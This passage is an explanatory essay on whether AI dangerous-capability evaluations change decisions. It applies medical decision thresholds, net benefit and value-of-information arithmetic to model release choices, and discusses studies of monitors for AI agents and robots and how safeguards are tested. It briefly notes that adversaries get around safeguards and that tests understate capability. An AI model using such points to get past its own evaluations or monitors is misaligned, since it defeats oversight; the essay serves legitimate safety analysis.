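# Dangerous Capability Evaluations and the Responses Available: When Better Estimates of AI Risk Change Decisions

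## What dangerous capability evaluations are for, and the claim about coarse responses

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as assisting with a biological weapon or breaking into a defended computer network. AI developers run these tests on their most advanced models, usually before release, and so do some government bodies and independent organisations. The tests provide evidence for deciding whether to release a model to the public, in what form and with what protections.

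*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the abilities that testers look for: psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, acting without human constraint, and knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. An ability on that list is not dangerous in itself, since a model with extensive knowledge of chemistry is mostly useful to chemists. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, counts an ability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a plausible route to harm. Whether it does so depends on the user. Even a very good explanation of uranium enrichment brings a reader with no centrifuges and no fissile material hardly any closer to a bomb.

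### One example from biology and one from cybersecurity

In biology, the result of an evaluation depends heavily on the choice of test. Early in 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But a score on written questions does not show whether a beginner could use the model to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to have either access to large language models or only the internet while they attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

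That is about four people against five, too few to exclude a moderate effect in either direction, and the result applies to the models of mid-2025. CSIS also describes a study of an intermediate task, writing laboratory instructions. Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. Models of roughly one generation therefore gave expert-level answers and much better protocols but no visible gain in laboratory work, so a decision-maker who had all three results could still not know how worried to be.

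Cybersecurity is easier to test, because the attack happens on computers and testers can build a realistic target. They usually use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into. In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. That network was small and weakly defended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder one, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke through in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

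AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so the result describes what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get out of them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) explains that testing without safeguards is useful because it estimates the harm an adversary with unrestricted access could cause, and adversaries do find ways around safeguards.

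### From a test score to a safeguard

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's view of how tests lead to action. The developer starts with threat modelling, which means working out who might cause severe harm, by what route, and what stops them at present. From this it derives a capability threshold, a level of ability at which access to the model would significantly increase somebody's power to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. Above that level, the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards.

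Testers cannot measure the threshold directly, because they may not run an experiment in which an amateur builds a bioweapon. Instead, they choose proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen, and set a score that stands for the threshold. If the model scores lower, the developer argues that it lacks the ability and needs no extra protection against that particular misuse. Shah and colleagues describe this as the typical use of the tests. If the model reaches the score, the developer adds safeguards to reduce the harm it can do once released. These include training the model to refuse, blocking dangerous requests with a classifier, monitoring use, and restricting access to vetted users. A separate team then attacks the safeguards to see whether they hold. Because models improve between rounds of testing, developers leave a buffer so that the tests trigger a response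 before the model reaches the real threshold.

Some tests cost far more than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice among the large developers, describes a rough order for escalating them. A developer can begin by comparing the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, the developer checks whether it removes a specific bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. The developer needs to simulate a large part of the attack from end to end, with and without the model, only if no bottleneck remains. This simulation is the most expensive test and the most direct.

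Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, start one step earlier, with the decision itself. In their cyber example, a decision-maker has to allow or refuse the deployment of an AI system, and worries about software developers who work inside critical infrastructure but have no security expertise. These developers can already program, so the capability that matters is the one they lack, which is moving from machine to machine inside the network without setting off the defences. The paper sets the threshold at code that manages this, and does damage, 10% of the time. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on such a figure while the test is being designed, so that nobody is still arguing about it once the score is in.

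Published company policies turn this chain into conditional promises, known as if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will tighten security, add deployment controls and monitor use in real time. The report also observes that these policies, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative risk threshold. A developer can therefore go from a score to a safeguard without stating how probable harm is. Any argument about the value of a better risk estimate has to supply that probability. Here, a risk estimate is a probability or an expected amount of harm if a model is used in a stated way.

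### Response options, coarse and fine

A response option is any action the decision-maker can take after an evaluation, such as releasing the model, withholding it, adding safeguards, limiting access or delaying release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows older risk standards in treating the choice among these options as a separate stage. Analysts first estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and then the decision-maker chooses whether to accept the risk or reduce it.

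A coarse set of options contains only a few, and they are very different from each other. The coarsest possible choice is between releasing a model and withholding it. Meta's framework is not much finer. Its three responses are releasing with mitigations, not releasing, and stopping development. A fine-grained set contains many options, which can differ in four ways.

A developer can set the strength of a safeguard at almost any level. Monitoring often relies on a classifier that estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful, and the developer chooses the probability at which the system intervenes. A lower cutoff stops more attackers but also interrupts more legitimate users, such as biology students.

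Options also differ in the domain they restrict. A developer worried about virology can block detailed virology protocols without restricting the rest of biology or anything else the model does.

They also differ in who gets access. A company might let only vetted security teams use a dangerous capability, or it might offer the model only through its own application, where it can monitor use.

Finally, responses differ in how long they last and whether they can be reversed. A developer can hold a model back for two months while it builds a better classifier, or start with a small group and widen access in stages. It can also shut off a model that runs on its own servers. But nobody can recall a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, once the developer has released them for download. Users can then strip out the model's safeguards, and the developer no longer controls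 who those users are. A company that publishes its weights therefore loses most of the finer options on the day of release, apart from whatever it changed during training.

Three settings on each of these four dimensions would give 81 combinations. Many would be pointless, but a policy with only two or three responses also leaves out nearly all the sensible ones.

### Three versions of the claim

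The claim at issue is that dangerous capability evaluations are useful only if the decision-maker can choose among fine-grained options. Somebody who says this could mean any of three things:

1. Without fine-grained options, evaluations are worth nothing.
2. Finer options always make evaluations worth more.
3. In today's circumstances, coarse options waste much of the value that evaluations could have.

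The three claims need different kinds of evidence. One case where a test improved a simple choice between releasing and withholding a model would disprove the claim that evaluations are worth nothing without finer options. The claim that extra options always make evaluations more valuable would be false if adding an option made even one evaluation less valuable. No single example can settle the claim about today's circumstances, which is a matter of degree and depends on how informative current tests are and which responses developers can actually use.

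### Words for what a test does to an estimate

The argument for the claim uses terms from medical testing, where they are easiest to understand. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Before any test, the probability that a given patient is ill, called the prior probability, is 10%. A test flags 80 of the 100 ill patients, so its sensitivity is 80%. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so its false positive rate is 10%.

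The test has flagged 170 people, and 80 of them are ill. A positive result therefore raises a patient's probability of illness from 10% to about 47%, which is called the posterior probability. A negative result lowers it to about 2.4%, since 20 of the 830 unflagged patients are ill. If the test had flagged ill and healthy people at the same rate, both posteriors would have stayed at 10% and the doctor would have learned nothing.

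A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous AI models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Gekker and colleagues point out that a test that misses a critical ability can lead to a risky release, while an overly strict test leads to needless restrictions and may make people distrust the tests by the time a real danger appears.

The analogy with medicine is weaker in one respect, which is that AI developers have far fewer comparable cases. Medical researchers developed their methods, including net benefit, for large numbers of similar patients. They can follow those patients, count how many turned out to be ill and calculate error rates. A developer may release several models a year, but the models and the tests change each time, and nobody has a large set of comparable models, some of which went on to cause a catastrophe. The sensitivity of a bioweapons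 evaluation and the prior are therefore both judgements. The same arithmetic still applies to a single decision, but anyone who uses it should vary the inputs and check whether the answer changes.

### The argument in premises

The case for the claim rests on three premises:

1. An evaluation is worth only the decisions it improves.
2. With coarse options, only a result that carries the risk estimate across a threshold changes a decision.
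3. AI evaluations seldom produce such a result.

Later sections test each of them. For now it is enough to see why somebody would believe them.

An evaluation is valuable only insofar as it improves decisions, a claim that is close to a theorem in decision theory. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a version of it for a firm that has deployed an AI agent to conduct job interviews and must choose when to repair it. If the repairs cannot respond to what the evaluation reveals, the evaluation has a gross value of zero and the firm loses what it spent on it. A finding is worth nothing exactly when the best repair is the same under every finding. Nothing in the model is specific to job interviews, so it can also apply to evaluations of bioweapons capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that the practical value of dangerous capability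 evaluations depends on whether their findings inform deployment decisions, since other priorities can override even an accurate result.

The threshold in the premise about coarse options is the probability of harm at which two responses are equally good and the best choice switches from one to the other. This threshold probability is different from a capability threshold, which marks a level of ability. If a developer can only release or withhold a model, there is one threshold probability. An evaluation might halve or double the estimated risk, but the decision stays the same unless the estimate crosses that threshold. With more options, there can be more thresholds, so a smaller change in the estimate may be enough to change the decision.

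AI evaluations seldom produce such a shift. The blog post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* asks the reader to imagine being the chief executive of an AI company who wants to know whether its newest model is dangerous. Some people point out that AI models now score in the top 1% on the Biology Olympiad and could soon be teaching terrorists. Others reply that such exams only measure how well a model can regurgitate what it has read. The chief executive is left about as unsure as before. Reassuring results have a similar weakness. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model can do.

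If all three premises hold, they best support the modest version of the claim, that coarse options waste much of the value of today's evaluations. Even for that version, someone has to show that finer options would recover a good part of that value. Concluding that evaluations are worth nothing without finer options would require replacing "seldom" with "never" in the premises. The premises also don't establish that finer options always help. That requires the further assumption that adding an option never makes an evaluation less valuable, which is much less obvious than it sounds.

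## When a risk estimate helps with a yes-or-no decision

Deciding whether to release an AI model has the same form as deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Medical researchers have worked out how likely an illness must be to justify treatment, and when a test improves the decision. Their methods also explain how a very accurate prediction can lead to worse decisions than no prediction.

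### Where the threshold comes from

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced the basic calculation to medicine in 1975. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who is ill, compared with leaving that patient untreated, and let H be the harm of treating a patient who is healthy. If the patient is ill with probability p, treatment has an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. The doctor should treat when the benefit is larger, which is the case when p is above

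t = H / (H + B)

At the threshold probability t, the odds t / (1 − t) equal H / B, where H is the harm of acting needlessly and B is the benefit of acting when needed. A doctor whose threshold for treatment is a 10% chance of illness, or odds of 1 to 9, must think that missing an illness is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) assigns scores to outcomes for colorectal cancer. A missed cancer scores −100 and a cancer found early scores −11. A needless procedure scores −1, because it might perforate the colon, and leaving a healthy person alone scores 0. Finding a cancer early therefore gains 89 points over missing it, while a needless procedure loses 1, so the procedure is worth doing when the probability of cancer is above 1/90, or about 1.1%.

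The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The drug is worth taking only if a person's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

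For an AI developer, the model being dangerous corresponds to illness, and a response such as withholding it corresponds to treatment. H is everything people lose when the developer withholds a harmless model, and B is the harm avoided by withholding a dangerous one. If B is 999 times as large as H, the developer should withhold any model with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

### When a test is worth ordering

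Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test flags 200 patients, of whom 80 are ill. This test has the same sensitivity as the one in the earlier medical example, but it flags 120 healthy people instead of 90. A positive result raises the probability of illness from 10% to 40%. A negative result lowers it to 2.5%, because 20 of the 800 unflagged patients are ill. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 10% would therefore treat after a positive result but not after a negative one.

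If the doctor gives the same test to a patient whose prior probability is only 1%, a positive result raises it to 5.7%. That is still below the 10% threshold, so the doctor would not treat either way. For a patient who starts at 50%, a negative result lowers the probability to about 19%, which is still above the threshold, so the doctor would treat either way. In both cases the test gives the doctor information but does not change the decision.

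Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived the two priors between which a test is worth ordering. Below the lower one, which they call the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. With Se for sensitivity and F for the false positive rate, and assuming that the test itself is free and harmless, the formulas are:

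- testing threshold = F × H / (F × H + Se × B)
- test-treatment threshold = (1 − F) × H / ((1 − F) × H + (1 − Se) × B)

At the testing threshold, the expected harm from treating false positives equals the expected benefit from treating true positives. At the test-treatment threshold, the expected harm avoided by healthy patients who test negative equals the expected benefit lost by ill patients who test negative. For the test above, with B nine times H, the two thresholds are 1.8% and 32.5%. The range between them is narrower if the test is costly or risky.

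The range of probabilities in which a test is worth ordering can shift a lot when only the stakes change. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports estimates for hospital patients who have HIV and may have tuberculosis. For an unstable patient, doctors' choices implied a treatment threshold of 3.4%, and a standard molecular test was worth ordering if the chance of tuberculosis before testing was between 0.08% and 23%. For a stable patient, the treatment threshold was about 80%, and the range for testing was 8.2% to 97%. A patient with a 50% chance of tuberculosis should therefore be treated at once if unstable but tested first if stable, even though the test is equally accurate for both.

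Even when the only options are to release or withhold a model, an evaluation can be useful, but only if the developer's prior lies in the range where the result could change the decision. The width of that range depends on the test's accuracy, and its position depends on the harms.

### Net benefit and the decision curve

Pauker and Kassirer's method suits a doctor who knows the harms and benefits for one patient. Researchers who want to know whether a test is useful in general have a harder problem, since doctors and patients disagree about those harms and so have different thresholds. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed calculating the value of a test separately at each threshold that somebody might reasonably hold. Their measure is net benefit:

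NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. The last factor, the odds at the threshold, converts false positives into the same units as true positives. At a 10% threshold, nine needless treatments cancel out one correct treatment.

In the example, the test gives 80 true positives and 120 false positives among 1,000 patients. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.12 × 1/9, or about 0.067. That is as good as treating 67 ill patients out of 1,000 without treating anyone needlessly.

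To be useful, the test must also have a higher net benefit than treating no one or treating everyone. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone includes all 100 ill patients but also the 900 healthy ones, so at a 10% threshold its net benefit is 0.1 − 0.9 × 1/9, which is also zero.

| Threshold | Treat none | Follow the test | Treat all | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
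| 2% | 0 | 0.078 | 0.082 | treat all |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0.077 | 0.077 | test and treat all tie |
| 10% | 0 | 0.067 | 0 | follow the test |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | −0.500 | test and treat none tie |
| 50% | 0 | −0.040 | −0.800 | treat none |

A decision curve plots these figures, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical. The line for treating no one is flat at zero. The line for treating all starts near 0.1, the share of patients who are ill, and crosses zero at a threshold of 10%. The line for the test starts lower, at 0.08, but falls much more slowly, so it is the highest of the three at thresholds between 2.5% and 40%.

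Those two limits are the probabilities of illness after a negative and a positive result. Following the test differs from treating everyone only for the 800 unflagged patients. Since 2.5% of them are ill, leaving them untreated is right for anyone whose threshold is above 2.5%. Following the test differs from treating no one only for the 200 flagged patients. Since 40% of them are ill, treating them is right for anyone whose threshold is below 40%. Hoessly (2026) proves in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that the same holds for any test or prediction model that flags some patients and not others.

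The threshold has to come from the harms, and Vickers and colleagues call it a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding to choose whichever threshold the decision curve shows the test doing best at. Doctors should first agree on a reasonable range of thresholds and then check whether the test is the best policy within it. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) do this in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* for 740 men with a raised level of a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. They judged that men might reasonably want a biopsy at thresholds between 10% and 40%, and over that whole range a statistical model did better than a biopsy for everyone or for no one. An AI company that picked its threshold after seeing the results could make almost any informative test look worthwhile, which is one more reason to set the threshold in advance, as Gekker and colleagues advise.

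### Why an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision

Researchers usually judge a prediction model by its discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match what happens, so that 15 out of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 15% turn out to be ill.

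A model with good discrimination can still lead to bad decisions, because it can rank patients perfectly and give them the wrong probabilities. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told his risk was 4% and would probably refuse a biopsy.

Calibration gives more protection. If predictions are right at every level of risk, then acting on them is, on average, no worse than treating everyone or no one. But it may be no better, even when the predictions are exactly right, as the 40% and 2.5% in the example are. Both are above a 2% threshold, so a doctor using that threshold will still treat every patient. The guarantee also doesn't extend to subgroups. In an example of Hoessly's, a model assigns an 80% risk to 50 people, which is correct for the group as a whole.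 The true risk is 90% for the 40 women but 40% for the ten men, so a doctor with a 50% threshold would wrongly treat the men.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, add that a model can be well calibrated on average yet imprecise near the threshold, where precision matters most. Neither measure shows whether using the model is better than treating everyone or no one.

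Whether acting on a prediction helps also depends on what the action does. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict when AI agents were about to fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The model's AUC was 0.94 across three agents. Yet the interventions cut one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark from 64% to 38%, because they caused many runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

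The rule that Vasudev and colleagues derive has the same form as Pauker and Kassirer's. If interventions rescue a share r of the runs that would have failed and ruin a share d of the runs that would have succeeded, then intervening helps only when the agent's failure rate without help is above d / (r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the threshold was about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time without help, which is above the threshold, and in the full test the best-supported gain from intervening was 2.8 percentage points.

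### The RESCUE study of robot monitors

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, October 2026) compared the usual measures of prediction with the value of acting on an alarm. It studied simulated robot arms controlled by AI models, and monitors that raise an alarm when a robot seems likely to fail. Because the robots were simulated, the researchers could save the complete state of a run at regular checkpoints, return to it and try something else. They either let the robot carry on or ran a short scripted recovery in which it paused and pulled back before resuming the task. They used the records of the runs to calculate how much would be lost by stopping and starting again. The study covered 1,562 original runs, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 continuations from the checkpoints.

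A robot's chance of still succeeding depended on the response available. In one setting, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a checkpoint from which the robot had a good chance of succeeding by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could either carry on or use a scripted recovery. In other settings, the same script made recovery less likely.

The researchers then worked out whether stopping and restarting at each alarm would lower the cost of completing a task, compared with never intervening. They set the cost of a restart at 1 and the cost of time so that a typical successful run cost 0.1, which made a restart ten times as costly as a typical successful run. In the two main settings, even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would lower the overall cost only if it raised false alarms on fewer than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs.

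Real monitors had less room for false alarms than that. One raised an alarm whenever the robot had made no progress for a while. In one setting it caught 88% of failures, but on average not until step 133 of 220. With so much of the run already over, acting on its alarms would save time only if it raised false alarms on less than about 1% of successful runs. The actual rate was 7.25%, so acting on them increased the average time per completed task.

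Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues evaluated 15 combinations of a monitor and a set of runs. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks on five common criteria of accuracy and timing. None of the 15 combinations passed on decision value, which requires that restarting at each alarm be better than never intervening.

The contrast is large, but the tallies are only descriptive. The criteria are related and the sets of runs overlap, so the 75 verdicts are not independent tests. The researchers assumed the costs themselves, although for the no-progress monitor the conclusion held when they varied the cost assigned to time tenfold. Every failed run failed by running out of time, which inflates any accuracy measure that reflects run length. The result also depends on how often the robots fail. On deliberately weakened robots, which failed more often, one monitor did lower the cost in three of six evaluations.

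When the alarms triggered the scripted recovery, a gentler response than a restart, the extra cost fell by a factor of between 3 and 13. In the two main settings, however, acting on the alarms still had no demonstrable advantage over doing nothing. The researchers also set each monitor's sensitivity to minimise cost on the validation runs. In five of eight cases, the chosen setting produced no alarms on new runs.

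*RESCUE* thus supports judging a prediction together with the response it triggers. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, likewise recommends that developers check whether the response to an alarm, for example running the agent again, actually solves the problem.

### What carries over to AI releases

The threshold formula and the comparison with policies that ignore the test apply to any choice between two actions, including decisions about releasing an AI model. For a developer, treating all means applying a safeguard to every new model, and treating none means releasing every model without it. An evaluation improves the decision only if using it gives better results than both of these policies.

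The developer has to name the response first. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) restricts decision curves to cases where a clearly specified action follows from the predicted risk, and "take the result into account" is too vague to qualify. The standard curve also covers only one action at a time. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) extends net benefit to a continuum of decisions, which is relevant when a developer has more than two options.

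Much of the rest is harder to apply to AI, partly because there are few comparable cases. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it to assess calibration precisely. No AI developer has 200 catastrophes to learn from.

Even for existing models, the outcome is usually unknown. If a developer withholds a model, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. If the developer releases it and nothing happens, the model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or no capable attacker may have tried yet. In *RESCUE*, researchers could return a simulator to an earlier moment and try the other response, but nobody can do that with a release.

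Anyone who has to guess an evaluation's sensitivity has reason to guess low. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluations are extremely likely to overlook important routes to harm or fail to bring out everything a model can do. Testers can partly make up for this if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as permission to train the model specifically for the dangerous task.

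A few known cases would leave a test's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, very uncertain. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (Cruz and Korthauer, 2023) represents the unknown sensitivity as a probability distribution and updates it with each known case. Suppose that testers had three models they knew to be dangerous and that an evaluation flagged all three. If every sensitivity was equally plausible beforehand, the 95% interval would still run from about 40% to 99%, so the evaluation might miss more than half of dangerous models.

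Better testing does not resolve disagreement about harms. Tuberculosis is a common disease with well-studied drugs, yet de Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated thresholds for treatment were around a 2% to 3% probability of disease, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. In a study from Rwanda, including regret and cost in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

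There is no reason to expect more agreement about AI. A company loses revenue when it withholds a harmless model, while most of the damage from a successful attack falls on other people. The company is therefore likely to set a higher risk threshold for withholding a model than the public would. CSIS wants evaluators to state, for every dangerous capability evaluation, which harmful outcome it concerns, what threshold it uses and how much risk the model adds beyond that from existing tools. This would at least make the disagreement visible.

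The thresholds may also be far lower than in most of medicine. Suppose the developer who withholds a model at a 0.1% chance of danger has an evaluation as accurate as the test in the example, with 80% sensitivity and a 13% false positive rate. By Pauker and Kassirer's formulas, the evaluation can change the decision only if the prior is between about 0.017% and 0.43%. A developer who starts at 1% should withhold even after a reassuring result, because that result lowers the probability only to 0.23%.

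A test can still be useful when the threshold is very low. A test of this accuracy can change the decision over a range of priors whose upper end, measured in odds, is always 26 times its lower end, whatever the harms are. But with a very low threshold, the whole range lies among probabilities that nobody can estimate well. One expert might put the prior at 0.01%, another at 0.1% and a third at 1%, and all three could defend their figures. The evaluation would not change the decision for the first or the third.

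When an estimate is unreliable and one kind of error is much worse than the other, it can make sense to act even if the estimate is below the threshold. Rothblum and Yona give the example of a doctor whose threshold for treatment is 5% and whose patient has a predicted risk of 4%. If the prediction is perfectly calibrated, the doctor should not treat. If it may be off by some amount in either direction, an underestimate would do far more damage than an overestimate, so the cutoff that minimises the worst possible regret is lower than 5%. By the same reasoning, a developer with an unreliable estimate just below its threshold should add the safeguard.

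Researchers disagree about what to do when net benefit is uncertain. In classical decision theory, the decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected value, even if its lead is small and statistically insignificant. Vickers and colleagues compare this to choosing between two bus routes home by taking the one that has been five minutes faster on average. On this view, uncertainty is only a reason to consider further research, and value-of-information methods can estimate how much that research would be worth.

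Cruz and Korthauer allow a more cautious reading, in which a hospital keeps its established practice until the evidence for a new test is strong, because switching too early can do irreversible damage. With AI, the effect of this caution depends on what counts as established practice. A company that normally releases its models would keep releasing them until the evidence of danger was strong, whereas a regulator that expected proof of safety would hold back the same models on the same evidence.

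## What an evaluation is worth before it is run

A developer has to decide whether to run an evaluation before it knows the result. In a value-of-information analysis, the analyst works out what the developer would do after each possible result and the expected loss from that choice, then averages these losses over the results. The evaluation is worth the difference between this average and the expected loss from choosing without it.

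### Perfect and imperfect information

The method goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which applied probability and utility to the economics of collecting data. Ronald Howard developed the idea in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. He pointed out that Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone, but the value of information to a decision-maker also depends on the stakes.

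Suppose a developer has finished a model that may be dangerous. Withholding it costs $100 million, whether or not it is dangerous, because nobody gets to use it. Releasing it costs nothing if it is harmless and $2 billion if it is dangerous. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of releasing it is p times $2 billion. That equals the cost of withholding it when p is 5%, which is the threshold probability above which withholding has the lower expected cost.

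At the developer's prior of 1%, the expected loss is 20 from releasing the model and 100 from withholding it, so the developer should release it.

Now suppose the developer could find out for certain whether the model is dangerous before choosing. There is a 1% chance that it would learn of a danger and withhold the model, at a cost of 100. Otherwise it would release the model and lose nothing. The expected loss falls from 20 to 1, so perfect information is worth 19. If L(a, s) is the loss from action a when the true state is s, the expected value of perfect information is

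EVPI = min<sub>a</sub> E[L(a, s)] − E[min<sub>a</sub> L(a, s)]

In the first term, the developer picks one action and takes the average loss over both states. In the second, it picks the best action for each state and then averages the losses.

Real evaluations are imperfect, and their value is called the expected value of sample information. The developer sees a result r, which changes the probabilities without settling the matter, and then picks the best action given r:

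EVSI = min<sub>a</sub> E[L(a, s)] − E<sub>r</sub>[min<sub>a</sub> E[L(a, s) | r]]

An imperfect test can never be worth more than perfect information, so no evaluation that costs more than 19 is worth running for this decision. Srivastava (2026) uses the same ceiling in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* to decide whether a company should pay for a trial of an AI system. The time an evaluation takes should count against the ceiling, along with the money spent on it. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* weighs the duration of chemical toxicity tests along with their price and the uncertainty they remove.

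### A test that is worth nothing

If ten of 1,000 models like this one are dangerous, an evaluation with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate flags eight of the ten dangerous models and 198 of the 990 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has a 3.9% chance of being dangerous (8 out of 206). That is almost four times the prior, but it is still below 5%, so the developer should release the model anyway. The developer should also release a model that passes, so the evaluation is worth nothing for this decision because neither result would change it.

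If the false positive rate is 10%, the evaluation flags only 99 harmless models, and the chance that a flagged model is dangerous rises to 7.5%. The developer should now withhold the flagged models. Withholding all 107 of them causes a loss of 10,700, and the two dangerous models that the evaluation misses cause a loss of 4,000. The average loss is 14.7 per model instead of 20, so the evaluation is worth 5.3 per model.

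Even with perfect sensitivity, the first test would not have raised the probability of danger to 5%. It would have caught all ten dangerous models but still flagged 198 harmless ones, so the probability after a positive result would have been 4.8%. A positive result multiplies the odds of danger by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Raising the probability from 1% to 5% requires multiplying the odds by about 5.2. The first test multiplies them by 4, or by 5 with perfect sensitivity, and the second by 8.

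The 5.3 can also be derived from the second test's net benefit, which is 0.0028 true positives per model at a 5% threshold. Each true positive saves 1,900, because withholding a dangerous model avoids a loss of 2,000 but incurs one of 100, and 0.0028 times 1,900 is about 5.3.

Information is worth nothing if no possible finding would change the choice. The first test is an instance of this rule, which underlies Zhang and Esposito's proof, and *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health* applies it to medical research. A developer can use the rule without arithmetic by writing down, before running an evaluation, what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing after every result, it needs some other reason to run the evaluation.

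There may well be another reason, since a test can be useless for one decision and useful for a different one. Srivastava invents a case in which a company runs an AI system that issues refunds in shadow mode, meaning it processes real cases but its decisions have no effect. The trial shows how often the system makes mistakes, so the company may still fund it to learn about the risk, even though it is worth nothing as evidence of savings.

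Two tests can be valuable together even if each is worth nothing alone, so a developer applying the rule can't judge each test separately and drop the ones worth nothing. Suppose the developer has two evaluations, each with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate, and their errors are independent. If both are positive, the probability of danger is 13.9%, and the developer should withhold the model. The pair is worth 8.2, although each test alone is worth zero. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for a rare disease, where neither the doctor's evidence nor an AI system's is strong enough to justify treatment, but the two together can be.

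### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker

The first test was worth zero. Even a worse test could not be worth less than zero if it were free and the decision-maker were ideally rational, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the problem to a puzzle about betting on a horse. One probability that the horse will win takes account only of who is riding it, and another takes account of that and much else. Each is correct relative to its evidence, so the puzzle is why the second is a better basis for a bet. Good answered that looking at more evidence, if it is free, never lowers the expected utility of the choice and sometimes raises it. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

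The proof compares two ways of choosing from the same set of numbers. This is what each action contributes to the expected loss in the running example, divided according to the result of the test:

| Action | If the result is positive | If the result is negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Withhold, test with 20% false positives | 20.6 | 79.4 | 100 |
| Withhold, test with 10% false positives | 10.7 | 89.3 | 100 |

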